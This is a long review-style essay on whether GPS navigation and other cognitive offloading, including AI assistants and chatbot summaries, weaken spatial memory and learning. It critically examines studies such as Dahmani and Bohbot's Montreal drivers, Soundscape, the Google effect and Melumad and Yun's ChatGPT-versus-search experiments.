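Hejtmánek and colleagues used eye tracking to record how long people looked at a GPS-like map while moving through a virtual town. Those who looked at it longest were worst at pointing to places and at putting them on a map. Looking at the GPS-like map may have stopped them from learning the town, but they may also have looked at it more because they were already lost.

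### What the averages mean

Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and combined the numbers from 18 of them. They expressed the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The last column of this table converts each correlation into the number of times in 100 that the heavier GPS user in a randomly chosen pair would have the lower score, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If GPS made no difference, that number would be 50.

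| What researchers measured | Average correlation with GPS use | 95% interval | Times in 100 that the heavier user scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | 56 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 | 58 |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 | 48 |

The effects are small, and the wayfinding result is not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it. Its interval is wide enough to include both a moderate harm and a fairly large benefit.

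Wayfinding here means reaching a destination efficiently, and people in these experiments mostly had the GPS switched on. In six of the eight wayfinding experiments, GPS users did better than people with maps, compasses or directions from strangers. This is expected, since GPS devices are designed for this task. Miola and colleagues say that researchers have hardly tested how well people plan routes and make decisions once they no longer have the GPS.

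The figure for environmental knowledge has a different problem, because it mixes the two questions. In some of the studies behind it, people took a test on a place they had just explored with GPS. In others, people reported their everyday GPS habits and then took a test on a new virtual place, without GPS. A low score in the first kind of study suggests missed learning, while in the second it might suggest deskilling. The experiments split evenly, whereas all five correlational studies were negative. Four of those five relied on self-reported GPS use, and the fifth was the eye-tracking study. This pattern is a reason for caution about the correlations, because people in those studies chose for themselves how much GPS to use.

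Miola and colleagues judged 16 of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias. None of the 11 experiments indicated that participants or experimenters were unaware of who was in which group, and ten did not report how reliable their tests were. Hiding the groups would be difficult, since people can tell whether they are holding a phone. Miola and colleagues also note that their checklist suits medical trials better than psychology experiments.

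### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot wanted to know whether years of GPS use affect how people navigate without it. They recruited 60 young adults in Montreal and kept 50 who drove at least four days a week. They interviewed each driver in detail to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use, and used two questionnaires to measure how often the drivers relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt. They then tested the drivers in their two virtual mazes, the one with changing pairs of paths and the one with the wall.

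Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse when the experimenters first changed the pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), drew poorer maps afterwards (−0.22), and relied less on a spatial strategy (−0.20). A correlation of −0.2 means that GPS use accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores.

These are some of the better results. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 33 correlations between three measures of GPS habits and 11 measures of navigation, and marked nine as significant. If GPS had no connection with any of the scores, we would expect one or two significant correlations by chance. Nine is well above that, although several of the measures overlap. For instance, the scores for the first attempt, the second attempt and both together appear as three separate results.

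The standard of significance was also lenient. With 50 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 to be significant in a conventional two-sided test, and only one of the nine was that large. Dahmani and Bohbot estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and used one-tailed intervals because they expected GPS to do harm. Resampling each correlation separately does not correct for making many comparisons, though they thought it did.

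One result counts against their explanation that GPS habits push people towards memorised turns and away from landmarks. If that were so, heavy GPS users should have done better than others once the wall hid the landmarks. They did not, and the correlation between lifetime hours of GPS use and errors was 0.04.

### The three-year follow-up

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back. They had not planned a follow-up, and many drivers had moved away or could not be reached, so only 13 came. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime showed a steeper decline in map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52 (interval −0.79 to −0.21). For the first attempt after the change of pairs, the correlation was 0.05 (interval −0.60 to 0.60). With 13 people, one or two unusual cases can create a strong correlation or hide one.

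Dahmani and Bohbot warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few people. Even so, they wrote that the relationship was likely to be causal, and the title of their paper states that GPS "negatively impacts" spatial memory. Their argument goes like this:

1. Heavy GPS users had worse spatial memory.
2. Perhaps people with poor spatial memory use GPS to make up for it.
3. If so, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction as poor.
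4. They did not. The correlation between lifetime hours and self-rated sense of direction was 0.07.
5. So GPS use probably caused the poor memory.

The third step is the weak one because it assumes that people with poor spatial memory know they have it, and the study gives reason to doubt this. In the maze with the wall, people's ratings of their sense of direction were not significantly related to any of their scores. In the other maze, people who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but then did worse after the pairs changed. Dahmani and Bohbot suggested that these people might be overconfident. If self-ratings are that unreliable, a person could have a poor memory for places without knowing it, and use GPS simply because finding the way without it is a nuisance.

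They made the same argument about the follow-up. People who used GPS more over the three years did not report a worsening sense of direction, so they argued that the decline in memory could not have driven the GPS use. But the follow-up had only thirteen people, and the interval for that correlation, −0.92 to 0.98, was far too wide to rule out that explanation.

Unlike the Montreal study, other research has found that heavier GPS users tend to think they have a poor sense of direction. Miola and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.25 between GPS use and self-rated sense of direction. They conclude that the influence may run both ways, with poor navigators turning to GPS and then getting less practice. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the difference GPS causes.

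### Larger samples and a three-month trial

Topete and colleagues surveyed 249 people, mostly students, about four uses of GPS: following turn-by-turn directions, planning a route in advance, checking time and traffic, and finding something like a petrol station on the way. The most common use was checking time and traffic, which even a person with a perfect cognitive map could not know. People reported using GPS less for all four purposes as a place became more familiar, whether their sense of direction was good or bad.

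Using turn-by-turn directions had the strongest link with a poor sense of direction (−0.46), while planning a route in advance had no significant link. Following instructions may be the harmful part of using GPS, or people who get lost easily may want instructions. The results fit both explanations equally well.

Sixty-one of these people also learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then pointed to them and placed them on a map. Their scores correlated at −0.34 with their self-reported dependence on GPS. The correlation with turn-by-turn use was −0.23, which was not significant, and the correlation with route planning was 0.01. Topete and colleagues treat dependence as perceived need for GPS, and people who are bad at finding their way do need it more. If using GPS weakened people's knowledge of places, the amount of use should predict their scores at least as well as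 dependence does.

Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 822 people in the United States with Sea Hero Quest, a phone game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real places. They found no significant association between performance and reliance on GPS, but they did find one between performance and weekly hours of video gaming. A simple correlation of −0.2 would very likely have been detected in a sample this size. However, the game tests wayfinding, and GPS might still affect how well people notice landmarks or draw maps, as Dahmani and Bohbot reported.

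Ishikawa's 2019 study may be the best correlational evidence for deskilling. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered the shape of routes less well. This held after he controlled for self-rated sense of direction and mental rotation ability, which partly addresses the concern that poor navigators are more likely to use GPS. Topete and colleagues point out that the navigation test had only three trials, so individual scores were not very reliable.

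Fajnerová and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether using GPS weakens navigation skills. Unlike the surveys, their study had participants navigate real places with GPS in augmented-reality glasses, for about three hours a week over three months. Compared with a group that had no aid, they showed no significant change in finding their way or estimating directions. However, Miola and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias, and three months is short compared with a decade of driving.

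Researchers have not shown that years of GPS use make people worse at finding their way in general, but they have not ruled it out. A small effect over many years would be hard to detect with the studies done so far.

### Scans of the brain

Claims about GPS and the brain often go beyond what Dahmani and Bohbot measured. They used mazes, questionnaires, and tests of memory and reasoning, but no brain scans. Earlier scanning studies had linked spatial strategies in the same mazes to activity and grey matter in the hippocampus, so Dahmani and Bohbot suggested that heavy GPS users may rely on it less. Their paper can't show that GPS shrinks the hippocampus, because they did not measure its size.

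Javadi and colleagues (2017) scanned people's brains as they travelled through a film simulation, sometimes choosing the way and sometimes following instructions at each junction. The hippocampus was less active when participants followed instructions, and it responded to the demands of navigation only when they chose for themselves. University College London announced that satnav "switches off" parts of the brain, in a press release that PsyPost (2017) republished. The phrase makes a temporary difference in activity sound like damage, but a brain region that is less active during a task doesn't necessarily work less well afterwards.

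The better evidence for lasting change comes from London taxi drivers, who memorise some 25,000 streets to get a licence. In 2000 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported that the rear of the hippocampus was larger in these drivers than in other men. A comparison with London bus drivers, who follow fixed routes, gave a similar result in 2006. In 2011 Katherine Woollett and Maguire reported that this region had grown in trainees who qualified, but not in those who failed. Years of intense study probably can change this part of the brain. Ordinary drivers have not done such study, so these findings do not show that they lose anything by using an app.

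### How much of this applies to AI answers

The best-supported finding is that people learn less about a place when a device chooses the turns. The equivalent prediction for AI is that a programmer who pastes in an assistant's thread pool will probably learn less about threads from that job than one who had to choose between the options. The GPS research gives little reason to think that the programmer will also be worse at learning about databases a year later.

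Even the modest prediction depends on why guided people learn less. Gardony and colleagues blame divided attention, because people keep switching between the device and their surroundings. Their aid showed the distance and direction to the goal but left the turns to the user, and people still remembered less. Dahmani and Bohbot think the main cause is that people with turn-by-turn directions disengage from their surroundings because they have no decisions to make. An experiment in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding* gives their explanation some support. People with a tool that showed the route just followed it, and they remembered scenes less well than people with a paper map that showed no route.

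If following GPS directions weakens knowledge of places because people stop making decisions, the GPS findings apply quite directly to directive AI answers. They have little bearing on AI if the main problem is divided attention, since someone reading an assistant's answer is not also trying to watch the road.

Drivers following a satnav still pass landmarks, such as a bakery, and may remember them next time. Someone who receives a directive answer about threads may never come across asynchronous code or separate processes, so an AI answer could teach even less about the alternatives than a satnav teaches about the area. However, an assistant's user can ask for the reasons and the alternatives and get them in seconds, while an ordinary satnav cannot explain why it chose the ring road.

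People may also use AI assistants differently from GPS. Drivers repeat many of their trips, and Topete and colleagues' participants said they used directions less once they knew a place. Someone who asks an assistant about threads on Monday, tax on Tuesday and a rash on Wednesday is like a driver who is always in an unfamiliar town. A programmer who works on the same code every day is more like a commuter and might gradually stop asking, or might continue because asking takes so little effort.

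The GPS research also suggests caution about surveys of AI users. People with a poor sense of direction tend to use GPS more, which makes it hard to tell how GPS has affected them. If a survey found that the heaviest users of AI assistants knew the least about programming, the simplest explanation might be that people who know little programming ask for more help.

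## Can navigation aids guide people and still teach them the area?

Few people who rely on a navigation app will go back to a paper map, so several research groups have tried to redesign the guidance instead. If people learn less about a place because a device chooses the turns, designers have two obvious options. The device can still choose the turn but add something about the place, as in "turn right at the bookshop". Or it can leave the decision to the traveller, for example by giving only the direction of the destination.

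In the town with nine junctions, an enriched instruction would still take a newcomer along a single route from the north-west corner to the south-east. An arrow pointing south-east would allow any of the six shortest routes, and the newcomer would have to look at the streets to pick one.

### Naming the building at the turn

Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, guided 46 drivers through a virtual city in a simulator. The route had seven turns and took about eight minutes. One group heard ordinary instructions, such as to turn right at the next intersection. A second group heard the name of a building and an obvious remark about it: "Please turn right at the concert hall. Here you can attend concerts." For the third group the remark was personal, so a driver who had named *Zoolander* as a favourite film heard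 that they could watch it at the cinema on the corner.

The drivers' only task was to follow the instructions and obey the traffic rules. Afterwards they had to recognise pictures of buildings, drive the same route without guidance, and draw a map. On the second drive, the group with ordinary instructions made 4.9 errors on average, compared with 2.3 for the group that had heard about buildings and 1.5 for the group with personal remarks. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so the personal remarks may have added nothing.

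The extra sentences did not make anyone drive worse. Gramann and colleagues also concluded that the sentences took no extra mental effort, but the difference between the groups' effort ratings was close to significant (p = 0.056), and a sample of 46 is too small to settle the question.

Drivers with ordinary instructions were worst at recognising the buildings where they had turned, and did better with buildings they had only driven past. Gramann and colleagues suspect that the word "intersection" drew drivers' attention to the junction and the arrow on the display. If so, a bare instruction may keep people from noticing their surroundings, and naming the building partly undoes that harm. The experiment cannot show whether the remark about concerts mattered, because no group heard the building's name without it.

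These results cover only route knowledge. The maps the drivers drew were too poor to score for survey knowledge, and the rater who scored them on other measures knew which group each driver was in. The drivers were also tested within an hour of the drive. *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge* (Ying, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) cites a later study by Wunderlich and Gramann (2021), which reported that landmark instructions improve learning in real surroundings too.

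Showing landmarks in three dimensions does not seem to help everyone learn an area. In *How does the design of landmarks on a mobile map influence wayfinding*, Kapaj, Lanini-Maggi and colleagues found no difference in what expert navigators learned using maps with flat or three-dimensional landmarks. The experts learned more when they looked at their surroundings.

### Adding the layout

An instruction can also include information about the wider area. In *Navigation assistance*, Münzer, Zimmer and Baus (2012) took high-school students on a guided tour of a university campus they had never visited. In the first experiment, 84 students saw directions either on an eye-level view of the path or within a view that also showed the campus layout. Those who saw the wider view learned the layout better, as measured by direction estimates and sketch maps, but strayed from the route more often.

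A second experiment suggests that the trade-off between guiding people and teaching them the area depends on the display. When 48 students used fragments of a map, they kept to the route well, whether the map always had north at the top or turned with the user.

*The effect of orientation instructions* (Krukar, Anacta and Schwering, 2020) came closer to testing a text answer, because some of its instructions were only words. In a laboratory, 84 people studied routes through fictional cities. One group received street names and distances. Another received turns grouped into larger steps, with landmarks at the junctions. The third received "orientation instructions", which also related the route to its surroundings, such as by telling people to go towards the city centre, pass McDonald's on their left and turn right before the church.

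When a map accompanied the words, people with orientation instructions remembered more landmarks and drew maps that independent raters judged more useful to a stranger, and they remembered the route no less well. With words alone, both richer kinds of instruction worked better than street names and distances, but the advantage of describing the wider area was less clear. The word-only test was also biased towards the richer instructions, since the plain ones mentioned no landmarks for people to remember. Krukar and colleagues told everyone to memorise the route, which drivers rarely try to do.

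*Navigating in Virtual Environments* (Meneghetti and Pazzaglia, 2021) gives a stronger reason to doubt that words can replace a map. In the study, 90 students drove a virtual path with nine turns while an experimenter told them when to turn. Beforehand, a third looked at a map for about a minute, a third read a 75-word description of the layout, and a third got nothing. The students then retraced the path, pointed back to the start and drew the path.

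| | Map first | Description first | Nothing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pointing error | 32° | 44° | 62° |
| Average drawing score (maximum 9) | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Drawings that ended in the correct quarter of the page | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The description may have given people a rough idea of where they were heading, but it hardly helped them draw the path. It was at a disadvantage, though, because it gave only the main directions, while the map showed every turn in red. The three groups were about equally bad at retracing the path, with 4.3 errors on average.

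Presenting the same directions in a second form may help less. Seminati, Hadnett-Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation*, tested 34 people in a virtual-reality driving game. After following both a voice and a map, people came closer to a landmark they had passed (a median of 90 metres away) than after following the map alone (104 metres). But they did no better with the voice and map than after riding in a self-driving car with no guidance.

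### A sound instead of directions

In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) tested Soundscape, a Microsoft phone app for people with impaired sight that leaves the choice of route to the walker. The app plays a clip-clop sound that seems to come from the destination, and adds a high "ting" when the user faces roughly towards it. Fifty-three Microsoft employees and interns, all with normal or corrected sight, had to find five places on the company's campus, including a volleyball court and a hidden door. About half followed the sound. The others followed turn-by-turn directions, which an experimenter read out because navigation apps could not place the turns accurately on the footpaths.

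Before and after the hunt, everyone pointed towards the five places from the starting point. They then pointed from a new spot and marked the places on a blank map. The newcomers were interns in their first three weeks, and the others had worked there for at least six months.

| Average after the hunt | Newcomers, directions | Newcomers, sound | Established staff, directions | Established staff, sound |
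|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing error from the start | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing error from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Error on the map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |
| Distance walked | 2,327 m | 2,293 m | 2,261 m | 2,196 m |

Newcomers who followed the sound ended up about as accurate as people who had worked there for months or years. They took more varied routes than the people with directions, yet walked no further. (Distance is an incomplete measure of cost, since a person who stops to think at every corner walks no further either.)

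The advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Newcomers with the sound improved 21 degrees more than those with directions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clemenson and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 80 people to detect it. Most of these researchers worked for Microsoft and were evaluating a Microsoft app.

More importantly, the sound let the walkers choose their own turns and also continually gave them the straight-line direction of the next place, which is survey information. A voice that said "turn left; the volleyball court is ahead of you on the right" might have taught them as much. Yet people who used a similar aid in Gardony and colleagues' study remembered less than people who had no aid. The findings could both be right, because following a sound may be better than following directions but worse than finding the way alone. Clemenson's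 team had no unaided group, so their study couldn't test the second comparison.

### Other decisions a walker can make

In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) varied how much a navigation system did for its user. Sixty-four people in Zurich followed the same 800-metre route, highlighted on a tablet map. The conditions differed in whether the system or the walker picked out landmarks, and in which of them kept track of the walker's position.

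For half the walkers, the tablet vibrated and displayed a description of each of three landmarks as they approached it. The other half chose three places themselves and typed a few words about each. Within each half, some always saw their position as a blue dot, while others had to press a button to see it for ten seconds.

At the end, the experimenters told the walkers that their keys were lost and the battery was flat. The walkers then had to retrace their route exactly.

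| | Position always shown | Position shown on request |
|---|---|---|
| Walker chose the landmarks | 3 of 16 made an error | 3 of 16 made an error |
| Tablet chose the landmarks | 6 of 16 made an error | 10 of 16 made an error |

Choosing and describing landmarks seems to have helped, which fits the generation effect, since these walkers wrote the descriptions themselves. They stopped a few times to type but did not take significantly longer, and nobody got lost on the way out.

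Having to press a button to see their position did not help people learn the area. The worst results came from people who had to press the button and had no landmarks to choose, although Brügger and colleagues had expected the most automated version to teach the least. In a typical walk, this group pressed the button 14 times, compared with 3 times for those who also chose landmarks. Pressing a button requires little thought about the street, so a designer who wants users to be "active" has to consider what they will be thinking about.

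### Which change has the better evidence?

Adding information to the instructions has better support than leaving the route to the traveller, at least for remembering landmarks and turns. Gramann's team found a large difference on an unaided drive, and experiments with layout information have generally found that people can take in more than a list of turns. The evidence for leaving the route to the traveller comes mainly from the campus hunt, where people both chose their route and heard the direction, so the two effects can't be distinguished. An experiment could separate them by playing the same sound to two groups and giving only one group turn-by-turn directions.

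The evidence that people learned without intending to is good for routes and weaker for layouts. The simulator drivers were not told to remember anything. The Zurich walkers knew a second task would follow but not what it was, although being asked to note places relevant to the route may have hinted at it. Clemenson's participants thought they were on a scavenger hunt, but pointing to the five places beforehand could have made them suspect a test.

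Repetition also helps people learn an area. Ying and colleagues had 45 people follow a route on a mobile map on three days within a week. The share of buildings for which they remembered the correct action (left, right or straight on) rose from 54% to 67%, and their average error in judging directions fell from 51 to 39 degrees. They knew a test was coming, so the result shows what people can learn with a map when they are trying.

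### Noessel's commuters

In his conference talk *Over-reliance and deskilling*, Christopher Noessel, then a designer at IBM, described a navigation prototype he had built that lets drivers choose their own turns and corrects their mistakes. From Monday to Thursday, fifteen volunteers followed a blue line on a virtual commute through Seattle that involved 12 decisions. On Friday they learned that their phone had not charged, and their decision times rose by 48%, which Noessel took as a loss of confidence.

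Another 15 volunteers had the blue line on Monday and Tuesday only. On Wednesday and Thursday the screen showed a goal, such as a particular motorway, and they chose the turn themselves. They saw a yellow warning if they chose a slower route, a red one if they took a wrong turn, and no warning if they chose well. On Friday, without the phone, they decided faster than they had on Thursday.

The design is appealing, but these figures do not show how much better it taught the route. They compare each group's performance on Friday with its own performance on Thursday, when the two groups were doing different things. In an invented example, people take 2 seconds per decision with the blue line on Thursday and 3 seconds from memory on Friday, which is 50% more time. People with the new screen take 4 seconds on Thursday and 3.2 on Friday, which is 20% less time. The second group looks far better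 but is still slower on Friday. It would be fairer to compare the two groups' Friday times and errors directly.

Noessel's colleagues at IBM raised a different objection. They said AI services are available about 99.99% of the time, so there was little reason to prepare people for the remaining 0.01%. That is less than an hour a year, and people could get a coffee while they waited. This was an unqualified version of the trade view, and the project lost momentum because of it. Noessel eventually replied that people also depend too heavily on an AI system when it is running but wrong. IBM's business staff found that problem much more interesting, and he later applied the idea to software for inspecting bridges.

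### A hypothesis about text answers

An AI answer could do the equivalent of naming the concert hall by stating the feature of the problem that makes its recommendation right. "Use a thread pool" would become "Your program is waiting for servers, so use a thread pool." The second version takes a few seconds longer to read, but the hypothesis is that users who read it will later do better without help. This goes beyond the driving results, because Gramann's team tested people on the same route again, whereas a programmer usually needs the knowledge for a different program.

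A reply could also leave the choice to the user: "Check whether the processor is busy. If it is, use several processes; if not, use threads." This might teach more, but a programmer who chooses badly has nothing like the clip-clop sound to follow and may not find out for weeks. The programmer probably needs some feedback after choosing, as in Noessel's prototype. The written layout taught little about the virtual path, and if the same is true for programming, a small diagram may work better than a paragraph.

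This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give each version to a different group of programmers, then a week later ask them all to speed up a computation-heavy program without an assistant. If the programmers who had read about waiting for servers tried a thread pool as often as the others, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

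## What people remember and understand when they can look things up

Following a satnav is a form of cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as physical action that changes how much information a task makes a person process, so that it demands less thought. Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Typing a question to an AI assistant also fits. The definition doesn't cover whether the person ends up knowing less, which seems to depend on what they offload.

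### Why people hand over mental work

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on reminders. In a typical one, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but have to remember that certain circles, such as number 3, go to a different side. They can keep this in mind or move the 3 next to the correct side straight away as a reminder, much as people leave a parcel by the front door. People set more reminders when they have three circles to remember instead of one, and when the experimenters interrupt them with arithmetic.

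In a later version of the task, people earned 10 points for each circle they remembered unaided and fewer for each one they remembered with reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders should expect 5.5 points per circle from memory, so reminders are worth using if they earn 6 points per circle but not if they earn 5. Most people used reminders more often than would have earned them the most points.

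One reason is low confidence. Suppose the same person believes they remember only 45% of the circles. They expect to earn 4.5 points per circle from memory, so they accept the reminders at 5 points and lose half a point per circle. In one of the experiments that Gilbert and colleagues describe, people's confidence predicted how often they set reminders, even though it was unrelated to how good their memories were. In another, encouraging feedback made people more confident and less reliant on reminders without improving their memory. However, *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* reports that false feedback in a different task changed what people thought of their performance but not how much they offloaded.

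People also offload to avoid effort. Even overconfident people used too many reminders, and paying people for good performance reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. Habit plays a part too. People who had been made to use reminders in an experiment tended to keep using them once they could choose, and their unaided memory was no worse for it, at least in the short term.

Gilbert and colleagues think that fears about such tools are overstated, and point out that refusing a useful tool also has a downside. In one experiment, people forgot about 45% of the circles without reminders and about 5% with them. This is a good argument for using reminders in that task, because people don't need to get better at remembering where the circles go. But these experiments awarded points only for the present task, so someone following the best strategy would give no weight to what they might have learned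 by doing the work themselves.

### Facts that a computer will keep

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on what has become known as the Google effect. In the best known, people typed trivia statements into a computer, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain." Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Everyone then wrote down as many statements as they could remember, without the computer. Those who expected the computer to save the statements remembered fewer. Asking people to memorise the statements made no significant difference.

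In another of the experiments, people were told which of six folders the computer had saved each statement in. They later recalled the folder for 49% of the statements, but recalled only 23% of the statements themselves. Wilmer and colleagues summarise the finding as a trade in which people remember less of the information but remember where to get it. However, the folders had an advantage because there were only six, all with plain names, and many statements.

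The best-known failed replication is of a different experiment, in which Sparrow's team asked people hard trivia questions and then had them name the colours in which words appeared. People were slower with words such as "Google", which suggested that the questions had made them think of search engines. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Sparrow's was one of the eight that did not replicate. Guido Hesselmann's 2020 replication was inconclusive. These results weaken the claim that people automatically think of the internet when they don't know something, but they don't show whether people remember less of what a computer has saved.

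In 2021, Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. A 2024 meta-analysis by Gong and Yang also reported a Google effect, but it combined outcomes as different as mental load and people's opinion of their own thinking, so it adds little on this point. The memory effect is probably real and depends on trust in the tool. If so, people who trust an AI assistant to remain available would remember the least of what it tells them.

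Forgetting a saved fact can also be useful. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study a list of words in a file, either save the file or close it without saving, and then study a second file. People remembered more of the second file if they had saved the first. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file was too short to interfere with remembering the second. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* accounts for this with a simple model in which memory is limited, so anything people keep in their heads leaves less room for other things.

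This suggests that programmers who leave the exact spelling of a command to an assistant might be better able to think about the program's design. But the participants in Storm and Stone's study had a second file to learn, and the experimenters made sure they studied it. A programmer who saves time by asking an assistant may spend it on the design or on something unrelated.

### Knowing that a test is coming

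Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff studied whether intending to learn protects people who offload. In three experiments with 172 people each, published in 2021, participants copied a coloured pattern on a screen. They could reopen the original as often as they liked, but some had to wait longer for it to open. Those who waited longer looked at the original less often and memorised more each time. They did worse at copying but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test, which fits the Bjorks' idea of desirable difficulties.

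In the second experiment, some people knew about the memory test in advance, and offloading still reduced what they remembered. In the third, the experimenters made some people offload as much as possible, and those of them who knew about the test almost completely avoided the loss. These results are somewhat at odds. One possible explanation is that constant access to the original left people with effort to spare, and those who had a reason to memorise the pattern used that effort to do so. Whatever the explanation, relying heavily on an aid does not have to prevent learning, though people who ask an assistant to fix a program rarely expect a test.

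What people do with material also affects how well they remember it, even when a device is recording it. Wilmer and colleagues cite a study in which photographing objects made people worse at recalling their details, though less so if they zoomed in.

### Losing the details and keeping the gist

Colour patterns and trivia have little structure to understand, so a person can forget them without losing a mental model. Some evidence suggests that people who offload lose details more than the general idea. In *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko gave people lists of words closely associated with a word that was not on the list, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" without "sleep". People who expected to have their written lists at the test recalled fewer of the listed words and more often falsely recalled the missing one. They could only make that mistake if they had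 picked up what the list was about.

If the same holds for explanations, someone could forget the name of Python's thread pool, which would be a small loss, and still remember that some programs are slow because they wait. But it may not hold, because seeing how the parts of an unfamiliar subject relate takes more work than seeing that a list of words is about sleep.

### Searching and feeling knowledgeable

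People who have just looked something up may also overestimate how much they understand. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported this in 2015 after nine online experiments. They asked one group to find explanations on the internet for questions such as how a zip works, and another group to answer without it. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched rated themselves higher.

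The group without the internet may have rated themselves lower because they had just struggled to explain a zip and felt ignorant. In one experiment, Fisher and colleagues therefore gave that group the same text that the searchers found, and the searchers still rated themselves higher. People may also have counted the internet as part of what they could explain, which Clark and Chalmers might consider reasonable. To try to rule this out, Fisher and colleagues asked people which of several brain scans would look most like their own brain while they answered. The searchers chose scans with more activity. The measure is odd, but it is hard to see how people could have counted the internet in it.

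Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh replicated the main result in 2023. In 2021 Adrian Ward found that people who had answered a quiz with Google's help expected to do better on a later quiz without it, and that this overconfidence went away when the search results came slowly. Speed may matter because a fast answer leaves people no time to notice that they didn't know it. AI assistants are also fast, but these experiments tested search engines, and the effect may differ.

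The experiments on confidence count against the idea that people learn more by searching than by being told. Fisher, Smiley and Grillo published a further series of experiments in 2022, in which people who looked up facts online before a quiz did worse than people who were given the facts, and overestimated what they had learned. For isolated facts, the effort of searching does not seem to have been a desirable difficulty, meaning one that improves learning. Typing a query and scanning for the answer takes work, but it involves little thinking about the fact itself.

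### A summary or a page of links

Gardening advice is different, because a learner has to decide what matters and how it fits together. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning about subjects like this from a language model with learning from ordinary web links. The paper includes seven studies and more than 10,000 participants, according to *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025). Most participants learned about a topic using one of the two methods, then wrote advice for a friend.

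Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes four of the experiments:

1. 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden with either ChatGPT or Google.
2. 1,979 people did the same task but could type only one query, after which they saw results that the researchers had prepared. The information was the same for everyone, but half saw it as a ChatGPT-style summary and half as a series of linked websites.
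3. People learned about leading a healthier lifestyle on Google, from either its AI Overview, which summarises the results, or the ordinary links.
4. Other people rated the advice from the third experiment.

People who learned from a summary spent less time on it and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into writing advice, and felt that it was less their own. Their advice was shorter and closer to what others in their group had written, and readers were less inclined to follow it.

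The second experiment is the most informative because it held the facts constant. In the others, the two groups may have read different things, since a summary might leave out something a gardener mentions on the fourth website. In the second, the remaining differences were how the facts were presented and how much work people did to open pages, decide what mattered and combine it. According to Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, Melumad's explanation is that people learn by doing this work.

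The experiment doesn't show which part of the work helped people learn. People with links also spent more time with the material, and time alone could explain some of the difference. If they spent twice as long and learned 50% more, people who read the summary learned more per minute, and a busy person might sensibly prefer it.

Hedrih reports the direction of the differences but not their size. With 1,104 people in two equal groups, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough to be statistically significant. If the difference were that small and we picked one person at random from each group, the ChatGPT user would do worse about 53 times in 100. The true differences may be much larger, but the large sample isn't evidence that they are.

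### Did the people with links understand gardening better?

According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, Melumad and Yun judged the depth of people's knowledge using participants' own reports, human judges and text-analysis software. None of these methods directly measures a person's mental model. A direct test would be to tell people that the friend's garden gets only three hours of sun, or that the tomato leaves have turned yellow, and ask them what to change.

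Self-reports are the weakest of the three. If searching makes people feel more knowledgeable than they are, as Fisher and colleagues found, then people with links would report learning more even if they had not. Readers' ratings of the advice avoid this problem, but the participants received the same pay however good their advice was, as Hedrih points out, so people who cared little about the topic could write two lines and finish. Short advice might mean that they knew little or that they did not bother to write down what they knew.

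The experiments also did not compare directive answers with domain maps. A chatbot asked how to plant a vegetable garden will usually cover sunlight, soil, spacing and watering, and may explain how to choose between crops, which is closer to a map than to an instruction such as "plant courgettes in May". The links gave people material to make their own map. So the experiments tested whether people benefit from putting a subject together themselves. The results are a warning about domain maps as well as directive answers, because a map in a chatbot's reply is also a finished summary, and its reader has not had to work out the main options.

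Adding links to the summary did not solve the problem. About 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked on any link, Science News Explores reports. This low rate is discouraging for Caulfield's proposal.

### Other comparisons of chatbots and search engines

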